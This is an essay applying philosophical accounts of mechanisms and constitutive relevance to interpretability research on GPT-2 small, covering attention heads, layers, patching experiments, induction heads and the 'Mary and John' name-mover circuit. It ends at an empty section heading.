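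However, the first two steps are part of the first three, which are part of the first four, and so on. If the whole activity is "computing the stream as it leaves layer 6", then computing the stream as it leaves layer 5 is a relevant part of it, and so is at a lower level by Craver's definition. Someone could try to build on this to argue that layers are levels.

The computation through layer 5 is part of the computation through layer 6, but this doesn't put layer 5 at a lower mechanistic level, because layer 5 is not part of layer 6. The computation through layer 6 has two parts, the computation through layer 5 and layer 6 itself, and neither contains the other. The steps can also be nested from the other end. The last step is part of the last two, which are part of the last three, so the final layer is innermost. Both nestings are equally genuine and they run in opposite directions, so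 neither gives a reason to call the early layers lower. Any sequence of steps, such as a recipe, can be nested in these two ways.

Layers in a network are related to one another in the same way as the stages of long-term potentiation. A change in the receiving cell's voltage causes the NMDA receptors to open. Both events are components of the whole process, but the voltage change is not a component of the receptors' opening.

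The mathematical notion of a function can also mislead, because it specifies only which output goes with which input. Adding 3 is the same function whether one adds 1 and then 2, or adds 5 and then subtracts 2. Only a particular way of computing the function has preferred parts. Claims about a network's parts are therefore claims about what happens when it runs, which suits a definition that ranks activities.

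### Abstract content in later layers

Another reason for treating depth as level is the familiar idea, from early work on image classifiers, that later layers represent more complex things. GPT-2 small fits this idea poorly. Even if every network fit it, the idea would only describe what layers represent, which wouldn't show that they are mechanistic levels.

Layers are easily mistaken for mechanistic levels because the things they represent can themselves be parts and wholes. An edge is part of the outline of a face, but it does not follow that the layer that detects edges is part of the layer that detects faces. Similarly, a cartographer might use a map of Paris to draw a map of France without the first map being part of the second. Psychology has a similar ranking in Craik and Lockhart's 1972 theory of memory. Its "levels of processing" depend on how deeply a person processes the meaning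 of something, and Craver notes that this is not decomposition into parts either.

The content a layer represents does not establish that the layer is a component of the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network merely represents from information that it uses. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A late layer could therefore represent something very abstract that has no effect on the answer.

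### A layer as a sum of heads

An attention head is part of its layer, so the parthood condition holds here. The remaining question is whether the heads in a layer are organised into a whole or their contributions simply add up.

The usual description of attention makes them look entangled. At each token position, each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces a result vector $r^i$ of 64 numbers, which is the weighted average of the value vectors to which it attends. The program stacks the twelve results into one column of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a large output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to something simpler. They split $W_O$ into twelve blocks, one for each head:

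$$
W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ \vdots\\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix}
= \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{12}\end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ \vdots\\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix}
= \sum_{i=1}^{12} W_O^i\, r^i .
$$

Each block multiplies only its own head's result. Engineers often prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs more efficiently, but the outcome is the same as if twelve separate heads each added a vector to the stream.

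For example, suppose a layer has two heads whose results are the numbers 2 and 3, with output blocks $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Together they add $2(1,0) + 3(1,1) = (5,3)$ to the residual stream. Without the second head, the layer adds $(2,0)$. The difference, $(3,3)$, is the second head's term.

In Craver's account, an aggregate property changes linearly as parts are added or removed, and stays the same when parts are swapped. A layer's attention output meets both conditions. Removing one head deletes its term from the sum and leaves the other eleven unchanged, because every head reads the same incoming stream and none reads another's output. Renumbering the heads, with each keeping its own matrices, leaves the sum the same. Elhage and colleagues call heads independent and additive and don't describe them as an aggregate, but the attention step of a layer is very close to one in Craver's sense.

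An aggregate can do things that none of its parts can do. Craver borrows the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's example of a ten-kilogram table, none of whose parts has a mass of ten kilograms. Attention heads are another example. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head in a one-layer model often makes characteristic mistakes. If it raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it then adds does not depend on which word it attended from. Two heads could avoid the mistake if one attended to "keep" from "in" and added "mind", and the other attended to it from "at" and added "bay". Their outputs only need to be added together, so the heads do not have to be arranged in any particular way relative to each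 other.

In an attention head, one set of weights determines where the head attends, another determines what information it moves from there, and the two combine by multiplication. This organisation makes a single head a better candidate for a mechanism than the twelve heads of a layer taken together.

The MLP step is also a sum, in which each neuron's activation $z_j$ multiplies its output vector $u_j$. Apart from a fixed constant,

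$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = \sum_{j=1}^{3072} z_j\, u_j .$$

No neuron reads the activation of another neuron in the same MLP.

Craver uses "levels of organization" broadly, for aggregates as well as mechanisms. In that sense, a head is at a lower level than the attention step that contains it. There is much weaker support for the claim that the attention step is a *mechanism* with heads as its components.

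### Interaction across successive layers

Algebra shows where heads start to combine. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of a model. The first run records where every head attends, and the second forces the heads to attend in the same way. With the attention patterns frozen, every head is a linear operation. Let $H_1$ be the sum of the heads in the first layer and $H_2$ the sum of those in the second, in a model without MLPs. Each layer keeps the stream and adds to it, so the two layers turn a starting stream $x$ into

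$$(1+H_2)(1+H_1)\,x = x + H_1x + H_2x + H_2H_1x .$$

The first three terms are the embedding and the heads acting alone. Heads interact only in $H_2H_1$, which pairs each head in the second layer with each head in the first. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 144 pairs, none of them within the same layer.

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back. Other pairs could in principle find the subject of the previous clause. In a virtual head, composing functions does make a new unit. Its two parts are in different layers. Both are at a lower mechanistic level than the pair, but neither is at a lower level than the other.

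In a normal run the attention patterns are not frozen, so an early head can also change where a later head attends. Induction heads depend on this. An earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, and the induction head attends to positions whose previous token matches the current one.

Elhage and colleagues tested how much virtual heads matter by running a two-layer model repeatedly with its attention patterns fixed, each time limiting how many heads a signal could pass through in succession. Virtual heads made little difference to the model's predictions, though the researchers suspect they matter more in larger models. The test does not measure how earlier heads affect where later ones attend.

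### Limits of the sum

In GPT-2 small, the formula for the attention step gives the exact vector that the heads add to the stream, apart from a constant, but it does not extend to everything that follows. Elhage and colleagues set aside layer normalisation, the rescaling before each step. This does not matter within one attention step, because all the heads read the same rescaled input. Before the unembedding, though, the network divides the stream by a measure of the stream's spread, which depends on what every head and MLP has added. If that measure doubles and head 9.9 adds the same vector, the head's direct effect on the score of "Mary" halves. Some architectures also rescale the attention output before adding it to the stream, so even the layer's own contribution is not a plain sum of the heads' outputs.

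The sum over heads also holds separately at each token position, but this does not make the positions independent. Within one head the attention weights must add up to one, so more weight on "Mary" leaves less for "John". The position a head writes to also matters, because a head in the next layer may carry the result from there to another position.

Heads that do not affect one another during a run may still have developed together in training. Elhage and colleagues warn that a head may give no weight to a token because another head already attends to it and does the same job. Looking at the first head alone would suggest that the job was not needed.

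The MLP makes the largest difference, and Elhage and colleagues left it out of their small models, although MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The MLP reads the combined output of all the heads, and its neurons do not respond in proportion to their input. For example, a simplified neuron might output zero for any negative total and otherwise output the total itself. If each of two heads contributes 1 and the neuron's constant is −1.5, the total is −0.5 with either head alone, so the neuron outputs zero, but with both heads the total is 0.5 and the neuron outputs 0.5. GPT-2's neurons have a smoother curve, but the same kind of interaction occurs.

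The answer depends on what counts as a layer. The attention step alone is close to an aggregate of heads. The attention step and its MLP together compute two sums in sequence, and the second depends on the total of the first in a way that no single head determines. For a behaviour that relies on a neuron like the one above, the attention step and MLP together meet Craver's conditions for a small mechanism, whose components include the two heads and the neuron.

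## How experiments tell a component from a mere cause

The prompt, the training data, the heads that copy the name and the rescaling of the residual stream all affect GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary". Only some of these are components in Craver's sense, and the rest are outside causes or background conditions. Craver based his test for telling them apart on how neuroscientists experiment on brains, and interpretability researchers run very similar experiments on networks.

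### Mutual manipulability

Craver's original test, in *Explaining the Brain*, is called *mutual manipulability*. X's activity is a component in S's activity if:

1. X is a part of S;
2. some change to X's activity changes S's activity; and
3. some change to S's activity changes X's activity.

He added that if changes carry over in neither direction, X is irrelevant to what S does. If they carry over in only one direction, the test is inconclusive.

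Conditions 2 and 3 correspond to bottom-up and top-down experiments, respectively. Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* illustrates both with research on long-term potentiation and memory. In the bottom-up experiments, researchers saturate synapses in an animal's hippocampus, or give drugs that act on them, and see whether the animal still learns. In the top-down experiments, they give an animal something to learn and record electrical signals in its hippocampus.

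A candidate component can fail the test in different ways. Blood flow in the brain increases while people perform mental tasks, but they can still do the tasks when an experimenter prevents the increase, so Craver ruled it out as a component. People need a beating heart to complete a half-written word, but the heart beats whether or not they are working on the word, so Craver treated it as a background condition.

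Head 9.9, which copies "Mary" to the end of the test sentence, meets condition 1 because it is part of the model. The bottom-up experiment is to ablate or patch the head and measure the scores. The top-down experiment is to change the names in the prompt and record the head's output.

### Changing a whole without its parts

"Change" has a technical meaning here, which Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether a barometer's needle causes storms, an experimenter should push the needle itself. Lowering the air pressure would also move the needle, but it could bring on a storm by a route that bypasses the needle. An intervention that reaches its effect along two or more routes is called *fat-handed*, and it cannot show which route produced the effect.

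In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), Baumgartner and Gebharter argued that every top-down experiment is fat-handed. Their example is the mimosa, which folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the base of the leaf release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. The folding consists of these events, so a touch sets off the ion release and the folding together, rather than changing the ions by way of the folding. Any other way of making the plant fold would have the same problem, because a whole cannot change unless some of its parts change. Bottom-up experiments escape the objection because a small change in the parts may leave the whole as it was.

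If condition 3 requires a clean intervention on the whole, nothing can meet it. The test then implies that nothing has components if it is a definition, and can never identify a component if it is only a sufficient condition. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (Romero 2015) describes the problem as a conflict among Woodward's theory of causation, mutual manipulability, and the arguments that parts and wholes do not cause one another. The philosopher Bert Leuridan rejected those arguments and treated constitution as causation running in both directions. Most mechanists reject his view because it puts every whole in a causal loop with its own components.

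Baumgartner and Gebharter also argued that even if researchers allow fat-handed interventions, the results prove little. If a touch changes both the leaf and the ions, the touch explains why they change together, and nobody needs to suppose that one is made of the other. They proposed using the fat-handedness itself as evidence. If researchers keep looking for new ways to fold the leaf, and every one also disturbs the cells at its base, a common cause alone would not explain why they never find a way that leaves the cells undisturbed. The best explanation is that what happens in those cells makes up the folding.

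This argument is unusually clear for a neural network because, apart from rounding and deliberate randomness, the same weights and input always give the same scores. The model's preference for "Mary" can change only if the input, a weight or an activation changes. Retraining the model to prefer "John" also changes particular weights.

### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts, and deny that scientists ever do. They call "fat-handed" a distraction because the usual worry is that an intervention changes two independent things at once, and a whole is not independent of its parts.

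In their new account, a phenomenon is a process that leads from an input to an output. When someone taps the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs away. The tap is the input and the backward movement is the output. Between them, a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML fires and passes a signal towards the muscles. An experimenter who taps the worm changes the starting condition of the process, and this change is an ordinary cause of the neuron's firing.

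They therefore propose *matched interlevel experiments*, three experiments and a matching requirement that together are enough to show that something is a component. The table gives the worm version of each and a counterpart for an attention head in GPT-2 small.

| Requirement | In the worm | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting the part alters the output | Disable the neuron, tap the head, and see whether the worm still backs away | Ablate the head and see whether the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks |
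| Stimulating the part produces the output | Drive the neuron with a current, without a tap, and see whether the worm backs away | On a prompt that does not call for "Mary", write in the head's output from one that does, and see whether "Mary" takes the lead |
| The part is active when the input leads to the output | Tap the head and record the neuron as the worm backs away | Run the prompt and record the head as the model names Mary |
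| Matching | The neuron's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all the experiments | The values written into the head are ones that ordinary prompts produce |

The matching requirement keeps experimenters from mistaking one activity of a part for another. If a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then makes it fire steadily at 80 spikes a second, the experimenter might record both as "activation", but they are different activities. The amount of activity can also fail to match. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, but no amount of brushing will kill the cell, as extreme stimulation of ALML can.

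Zeroing a head's output often breaks the matching requirement, because ordinary prompts may never produce an output of zero. Activation patching meets it more easily, since the head itself produced the stored value on a real prompt. However, the match covers only that head, so the patched value may still be combined with activations elsewhere in the network that would never normally occur with it.

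Craver and colleagues also hold that these experiments detect whether a part is *causally between* the input and the output, meaning that the input affects the part and the part affects the output. On their view, this is what makes the part a component. Passing the experiments is sufficient evidence of this, but a component can fail them. A person can lose one kidney without any change in the concentration of the blood plasma, because the other kidney takes over, yet both are components in regulating it. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals, fails some of the experiments for a different reason. Removing it stops the bicycle, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling does not change it.

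Evidence about the timing of events and how the parts connect can also help in such cases. Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, asks whether manipulation-based accounts have overlooked an important source of evidence, and whether the 2021 proposal describes what scientists do or only what would suffice. For a transformer, some of the evidence about connections is available without further experiments, because the weights and the order of the layers limit which heads can influence which.

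### What the new account gives up

Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the 2021 account abandons what made the original attractive. Craver wanted to separate components from everything else, so that one could criticise an explanation for including irrelevant parts. The new experiments can show that something is a component but not that it isn't, because a part that fails them may still be a component, as a kidney is.

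They also point out that if the phenomenon is the link between tap and retreat, tapping a worm does not change it. Changing it would mean rewiring the worm's nervous system. The equivalent for GPT-2 small is retraining, since a new prompt changes the input but not the link between input and output. The experiments therefore measure ordinary cause and effect between separate events, and constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation.

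The 2021 account also drops the condition that a component must be part of the system, and Craver and colleagues regard this as an advantage. Suppose a language model sends a sum to an external calculator and copies the result into its answer. The calculator is causally between the prompt and the answer, and it could pass every experiment in the table. Counting it as a component is acceptable if the phenomenon is "the model with its tools answers the question", but wrong if someone wants to know how the network does arithmetic.

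Baumgartner and Casini's other complaint is that "causally between" has no clear meaning. It might mean only that a chain of causal arrows runs from the input through the part to the output. Recording the part and then either inhibiting or stimulating it would be enough to show this, so the other experiment and the matching requirement would be unnecessary. Or it might mean that some actual value of the input produces a value of the part that affects the output. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and very low testosterone makes hair grow. But if the drug cannot lower testosterone far enough, it never causes hair growth by this route, even though each link in the chain is real.

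On this stricter meaning, a part can pass every experiment without carrying any influence from input to output. Baumgartner and Casini construct an abstract case, which one can translate into a network with two heads, P and Q, and three types of prompt:

- On type 1, P is always active, and the output depends on P and Q together. Ablating P changes the output.
- On type 2, the output follows P, but P ignores the input. Stimulating P changes the output.
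- On type 3, P follows the input, but the output follows only Q. Recording P shows it responding.

An experimenter who ran each experiment on a different type of prompt would conclude that P is a component, although no prompt causes information to flow through P to the output.

Activation patching avoids this error if the two prompts differ only in the input under study. The patch gives P the value it has on the other prompt and leaves everything earlier in the network unchanged. On types 1 and 2, P has the same value for both prompts, so the patch changes nothing. On type 3, the value changes, but the output doesn't depend on it. Patching correctly shows no effect in all three cases because it tests both links together, on the same kind of prompt.

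The bicycle bracket suggests a looser meaning that also includes stable conditions the process depends on. But gravity and road friction are such conditions too. The natural way to include the bracket and exclude gravity is to say that only the bracket is part of the bicycle, but that relies on a whole with parts, which the new account no longer does.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their *No De-Coupling* theory, which develops the earlier argument from fat-handedness. On this theory, a component belongs to a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also affects something in the set, however far researchers widen the search for causes. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps in different sets, and the bracket does not. The theory can rule things out only provisionally, because someone may always find a new cause. Şerban and Holm had already argued that the theory describes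 memory research better than mutual manipulability does.

### Whether anything is left beyond mediation

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the 2021 account removes the incoherence, but argues that it does so by reducing constitution to *causal mediation*, in which a cause produces its effect through something intermediate. Classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, satisfy the requirements for matched experiments. In her view, they establish mediation and give no reason to add a second relation called constitution. She rejects several defences, including an appeal to mechanistic levels. She thinks mechanistic explanations are powerful because of the methods scientists have for investigating complicated causal structures at many scales.

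Craver and colleagues accept part of this. They describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation and welcome the link with causal modelling. But they insist that there are still levels, because the whole process from tap to retreat is at a higher level than its steps.

Neural networks are a good place to test the disagreement because researchers can record every intermediate value and set it to anything they like, which nobody can do in a brain. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a network as a complete causal graph in which each head or neuron is a mediator. If researchers recorded and set the values of every unit, in every combination and on every input, they would know everything about how the output depends on the units, and no further experiment could reveal a separate relation of constitution. Şerban's conclusion therefore seems right as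 a claim about what experiments on networks detect.

Mediation does not determine which units researchers should examine, however. If they copy the whole residual stream, at every position, from one prompt's run into another's after layer 6, the rest of the network will compute exactly as it did for the first prompt. The stream fully mediates the behaviour, but the same would be true of any behaviour, so the result explains none of them. Mueller remarks that all the information passes through these vectors, and that such coarse units are generally hard to interpret. A head or a group of heads makes a better component when its role is specific enough to describe.

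Mediation also doesn't establish which processes contain which others. The process from prompt to "Mary" contains a shorter one that detects the repeated "John" and directs the name movers away from it. Researchers can find the shorter process's components by running the same experiments between its own input and output.

Changing the endpoint of a search can reveal features it missed, as Mueller found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had looked for the features that make the model continue numbered lists. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but missed the features leading up to it because they kept only those with a measurable effect on the final prediction. Mueller repeated the search, taking the activity of the layer 3 feature as the output to explain. He found features in the earliest layer that detect particular numbers, then features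 for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences.

Mediation with different endpoints therefore gives "lower level" a definite meaning in a network. X is lower than S when X mediates within the process that S carries out. This definition won't satisfy anyone who wants constitution to be a relation of its own kind, and Şerban would say it describes only causal structure. But it still distinguishes a head inside a process from a head that merely comes before it.

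### Two heads that do the same job

Ablating a single unit can fail to reveal a real component. Suppose heads A and B each add 4 to the evidence for "Mary" when they work and 0 when an experimenter ablates them. The MLP that reads their total ignores anything above 4, and "John" starts with an advantage of 2. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the two contributions, the lead of "Mary" over "John" is

$$\text{lead} = \min(a+b,\,4) - 2 .$$

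With both heads working, the total is 8, the MLP uses only 4 of it, and "Mary" leads by 2. Ablating either A or B alone reduces the total to 4 but leaves the lead at 2. Ablating both changes the lead to −2, and the model outputs "John". Ablating one head at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though the model needs at least one of them to output "Mary".

For comparison, suppose the MLP responds only to evidence above 4, so that the model needs both heads:

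$$\text{lead} = \max(a+b-4,\,0) - 2 .$$

| Heads working | Lead when either head suffices | Lead when the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 2 | −2 |
| B only | 2 | −2 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |

The "A only" row describes two experiments, ablating B in a working model and restoring A in a model with both heads off. When either head suffices, ablating B appears to do nothing, while restoring A appears to rescue the whole behaviour. When the model needs both, ablating B appears to destroy the whole behaviour, while restoring A appears to do nothing. Researchers who copy activations in only one direction will therefore miss one of the two arrangements.

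Adding up the effects of single ablations also gives the wrong total. In both arrangements, ablating the pair lowers the lead by 4, but the separate effects add up to 0 when either head suffices and to 8 when the model needs both. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found the same kinds of error in the Mary-and-John circuit of GPT-2 small. Activation patching missed some components whose importance depends on the state of other components, and it overstated the importance of others. The paper shows that the usual measure of a component's effect includes its interactions with the rest of the network. These interactions are negligible when the network responds almost linearly between the original and patched values, and they grow with the distance between those values. In the toy example, the cap at 4 makes the response nonlinear and so causes the errors.

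Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reading the interactions as a warning that conclusions about one component may not hold on other prompts, and that ranking components one by one will miss some mechanisms. Finding those mechanisms means testing units in combination, and the number of tests grows quickly. The heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller calls the general problem overdetermination and argues that methods based on removing a cause will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. In real networks, later units also sometimes change what they contribute after an ablation. In the toy, nothing compensates, because B was already contributing as much as A.

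Head A fails the inhibition experiment but passes the other two, so matched experiments leave its status open. The philosophers Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke proposed a criterion, based on J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes, that counts any necessary member of a sufficient collection as a component. A is a necessary member of one such collection (A and the MLP, without B), so it qualifies, and so does B. Craver and colleagues think this criterion may help with redundancy, but say that work remains to combine it with their own account. The No De-Coupling theory would presumably count both heads as well, as it counts both kidneys.

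### Conditions that every behaviour needs

The opposite mistake is to count something as a component because the behaviour fails without it. An example is the rescaling of the residual stream before the unembedding. Suppose "Mary" has a lead of 40 before rescaling, and rescaling divides the stream by 20, leaving a lead of 2. If these two names were the only options, "Mary" would have a probability of about 88%. If an experimenter sets the output of the rescaling step to zero, the lead falls to 0 and the probability to 50%. Judged by ablation, the rescaling step matters as much as any name mover.

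Rescaling also does well on the recording experiment, because the network recalculates the divisor for each prompt. It fails the stimulation experiment, because it can strengthen a preference that the heads have produced but cannot create one. Halving the divisor to 10 raises the lead from 2 to 4 and the probability to about 98%, but on a prompt where the stream favours neither name, the lead stays at 0.

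The matching requirement also makes the rescaling step look less important. If ordinary prompts give divisors between 18 and 22, changes within that range move the probability only between about 86% and 90%. The dramatic result came from a value the network never uses. But failing the matched experiments proves nothing, so they cannot rule out the rescaling step as a component. Baumgartner and Casini identified this weakness.

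It helps to state the phenomenon more exactly. In the toy example, dividing by a positive number never changes which name is ahead. Rescaling therefore doesn't explain why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", though it helps explain why the model gives "Mary" 88% and not 98%. Researchers who measure only probabilities may wrongly conclude that rescaling contributes to the ranking, which the heads produce.

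Comparing tasks also helps, since zeroing this step would ruin the model's answers to everything. This is not conclusive, because a part can contribute to many behaviours and still be a component in each. For example, it is unclear whether the first layer's MLP in GPT-2 small is a component in the Mary-and-John task. The task depends on it, but the circuit leaves it out. To find out whether the MLP does something specific to the task, a researcher could patch in its output from a prompt that differs only in the names. Unlike removing the MLP, this would test whether it carries information about who is who.

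## Algorithms found spread across several layers

The heads in one layer run in parallel, as do the neurons in one MLP, so an algorithm whose second step needs the result of its first takes at least two successive stages of the network. Researchers have traced several such algorithms in trained transformers. Three of the best known (induction heads, the Mary-and-John circuit and modular addition) date from 2021 to 2023. Barez and colleagues list them as early work in the spread of circuit research from image classifiers to language models. The fourth case here, from 2025, is two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

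### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer transformers that they had trained without MLPs, so they only had to explain the attention heads. After a sequence "A B … A", an induction head raises the score of B, whatever A and B are.

Take the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs" and treat each word as one token. To continue it with "Dursley", the network has to find the earlier "Mrs" and copy the word after it. A single head in an ordinary transformer cannot do this. Its key at "Dursley" comes from the residual stream at that position. At the start, that stream contains only the word "Dursley" and its position, with no trace of the "Mrs" before it. The network solves the problem in three steps:

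1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Mrs" computes a query from that word. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Dursley" encodes "Mrs". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The head's value at that position encodes "Dursley" itself. The head copies this to the final position and so raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

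| Position | Token | What the first layer adds | Match with the query "Mrs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | Nothing useful | No |
| 2 | Dursley | "The previous token was Mrs" | Yes |
| 3 | saw | "The previous token was Dursley" | No |
| 4 | Mrs | "The previous token was saw" | No |

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the first two steps *K-composition*, because one head's output becomes part of another head's key. In simplified form, the score that determines how strongly the induction head at position $t$ attends to position $t'$ is

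$$s_{t,t'} = e_t^{\top}\, W\, e_{t'-1},$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the token at $t$, and $W$ gives a large value when the two tokens are the same. For the table above, $s_{4,2}$ compares token 4 with token 1, and both are "Mrs". The shift from $t'$ to $t'-1$ comes from the first layer, while $W$ multiplies together weights from both heads. The matching rule therefore belongs to neither layer alone.

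Describing the layers one at a time would miss this rule. The first layer would appear to contain a head that copies the previous token for no apparent reason. The second would appear to contain a head that attends from "Mrs" to "Dursley", although the two words have nothing in common. The mechanism has a part in each layer, much as a synapse has a part in each of two cells. However, a single head in one layer does both the matching and the copying.

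Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still found the right positions. They also compared the weights of every pair of heads and concluded that a single first-layer head supplied the shifted keys. A software bug distorted the published diagram of that comparison, which they later corrected.

### What training experiments added

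Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They measured *in-context learning* as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never developed induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

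The researchers ran the opening of *Harry Potter* through models from before and after the transition. The later models were better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. They were worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" and an induction head would predict that name again.

A change to the architecture tested why a second layer is necessary. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

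$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A head that puts most of the weight on $k_{j-1}$ already has the shifted key that the previous-token head would have supplied. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. The number of layers that an algorithm occupies therefore depends on what the architecture provides, so "a two-layer algorithm" describes pattern completion in a standard transformer and not pattern completion as such.

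The causal evidence is strongest for small models. In those without MLPs, ablating induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and relied mostly on correlation. They note that other kinds of cooperation between layers might develop during the same period of training and account for some of the in-context learning. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also attended to the matching word in a translation, or to an earlier example of the same category. They suggest that these heads apply the same mechanism to more abstract information, but they could not verify this in a model with MLPs.

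Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second way for two layers to complete the pattern, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes alongside the first. In this second mechanism, an early head at the final "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its *position*, 1. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one, to 2, and attends to "Dursley". This is *Q-composition*, because the early head's output becomes part of the later head's query. It requires a model that writes positions into the residual stream, which Olsson and colleagues' own models do not do.

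Both mechanisms take two layers and give the same answer, but they store information at different token positions. With K-composition, the first layer marks "Dursley" as the word after "Mrs" before the second "Mrs" appears. With Q-composition, the first layer contributes only at the second "Mrs". A description by layer would miss this difference unless it also recorded token positions.

Later work has found the same split between layers in other settings. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) examines a two-layer model that learns to label items from examples in its prompt. The first layer combines each item with its label in one vector, and the second finds the matching item and copies its label. Sawant and Krejčí's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers froze chosen activations during training to find out why induction heads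 appear so suddenly, and divided the induction-head circuit into three smaller ones.

### The circuit that picks "Mary"

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that would solve this task: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the remaining one. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, then worked backwards from the model's output.

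Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, a selective form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change affect only a chosen target, such as the final scores or the queries of certain later heads. All other heads kept their original outputs. This separates a head's direct effect on the target from effects that pass through other heads. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the scores directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back through the network, and found seven classes of heads.

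| Class | Heads (layer.head, from zero) | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and record much the same thing |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Bring that record to the end and steer the name movers away from "John" |
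| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Contribute little until an experimenter ablates the name movers |

The longest chain in the table has four classes of heads, each of which depends on the output of the one before. Previous-token heads supply keys to induction heads, whose output S-inhibition heads use to change the queries of the name movers. Duplicate-token heads provide a shorter route that doesn't depend on previous-token heads. One step of the algorithm, detecting that "John" occurs twice, is therefore spread across layers 0, 3, 5 and 6.

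The early heads mainly pass on a location. Wang and colleagues showed this by patching the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences that changed either which name was repeated or where it first appeared. They found that the lead of "Mary" over "John" roughly followed

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the signal about position is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the signal about the name is original, random or reversed. With the original position and a random name, the formula gives 2.31, and the measured lead was 2.45. With both reversed it gives −3.30, against a measured −3.16, so the model then prefers "John".

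Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads gave a similar result. Altering the position signal in their output lowered the lead at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads would normally promote "went", the word that followed the first "John", but here later heads use their output as a pointer to "John".

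A summary by layer would also merge heads that oppose each other. In layer 10, head 10.0 raises the score of "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it. The layer's total would show only the net effect, so it would give no reason to look for negative heads like 10.7. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions and so reduce the penalty for confident mistakes.

### How well the circuit accounts for the behaviour

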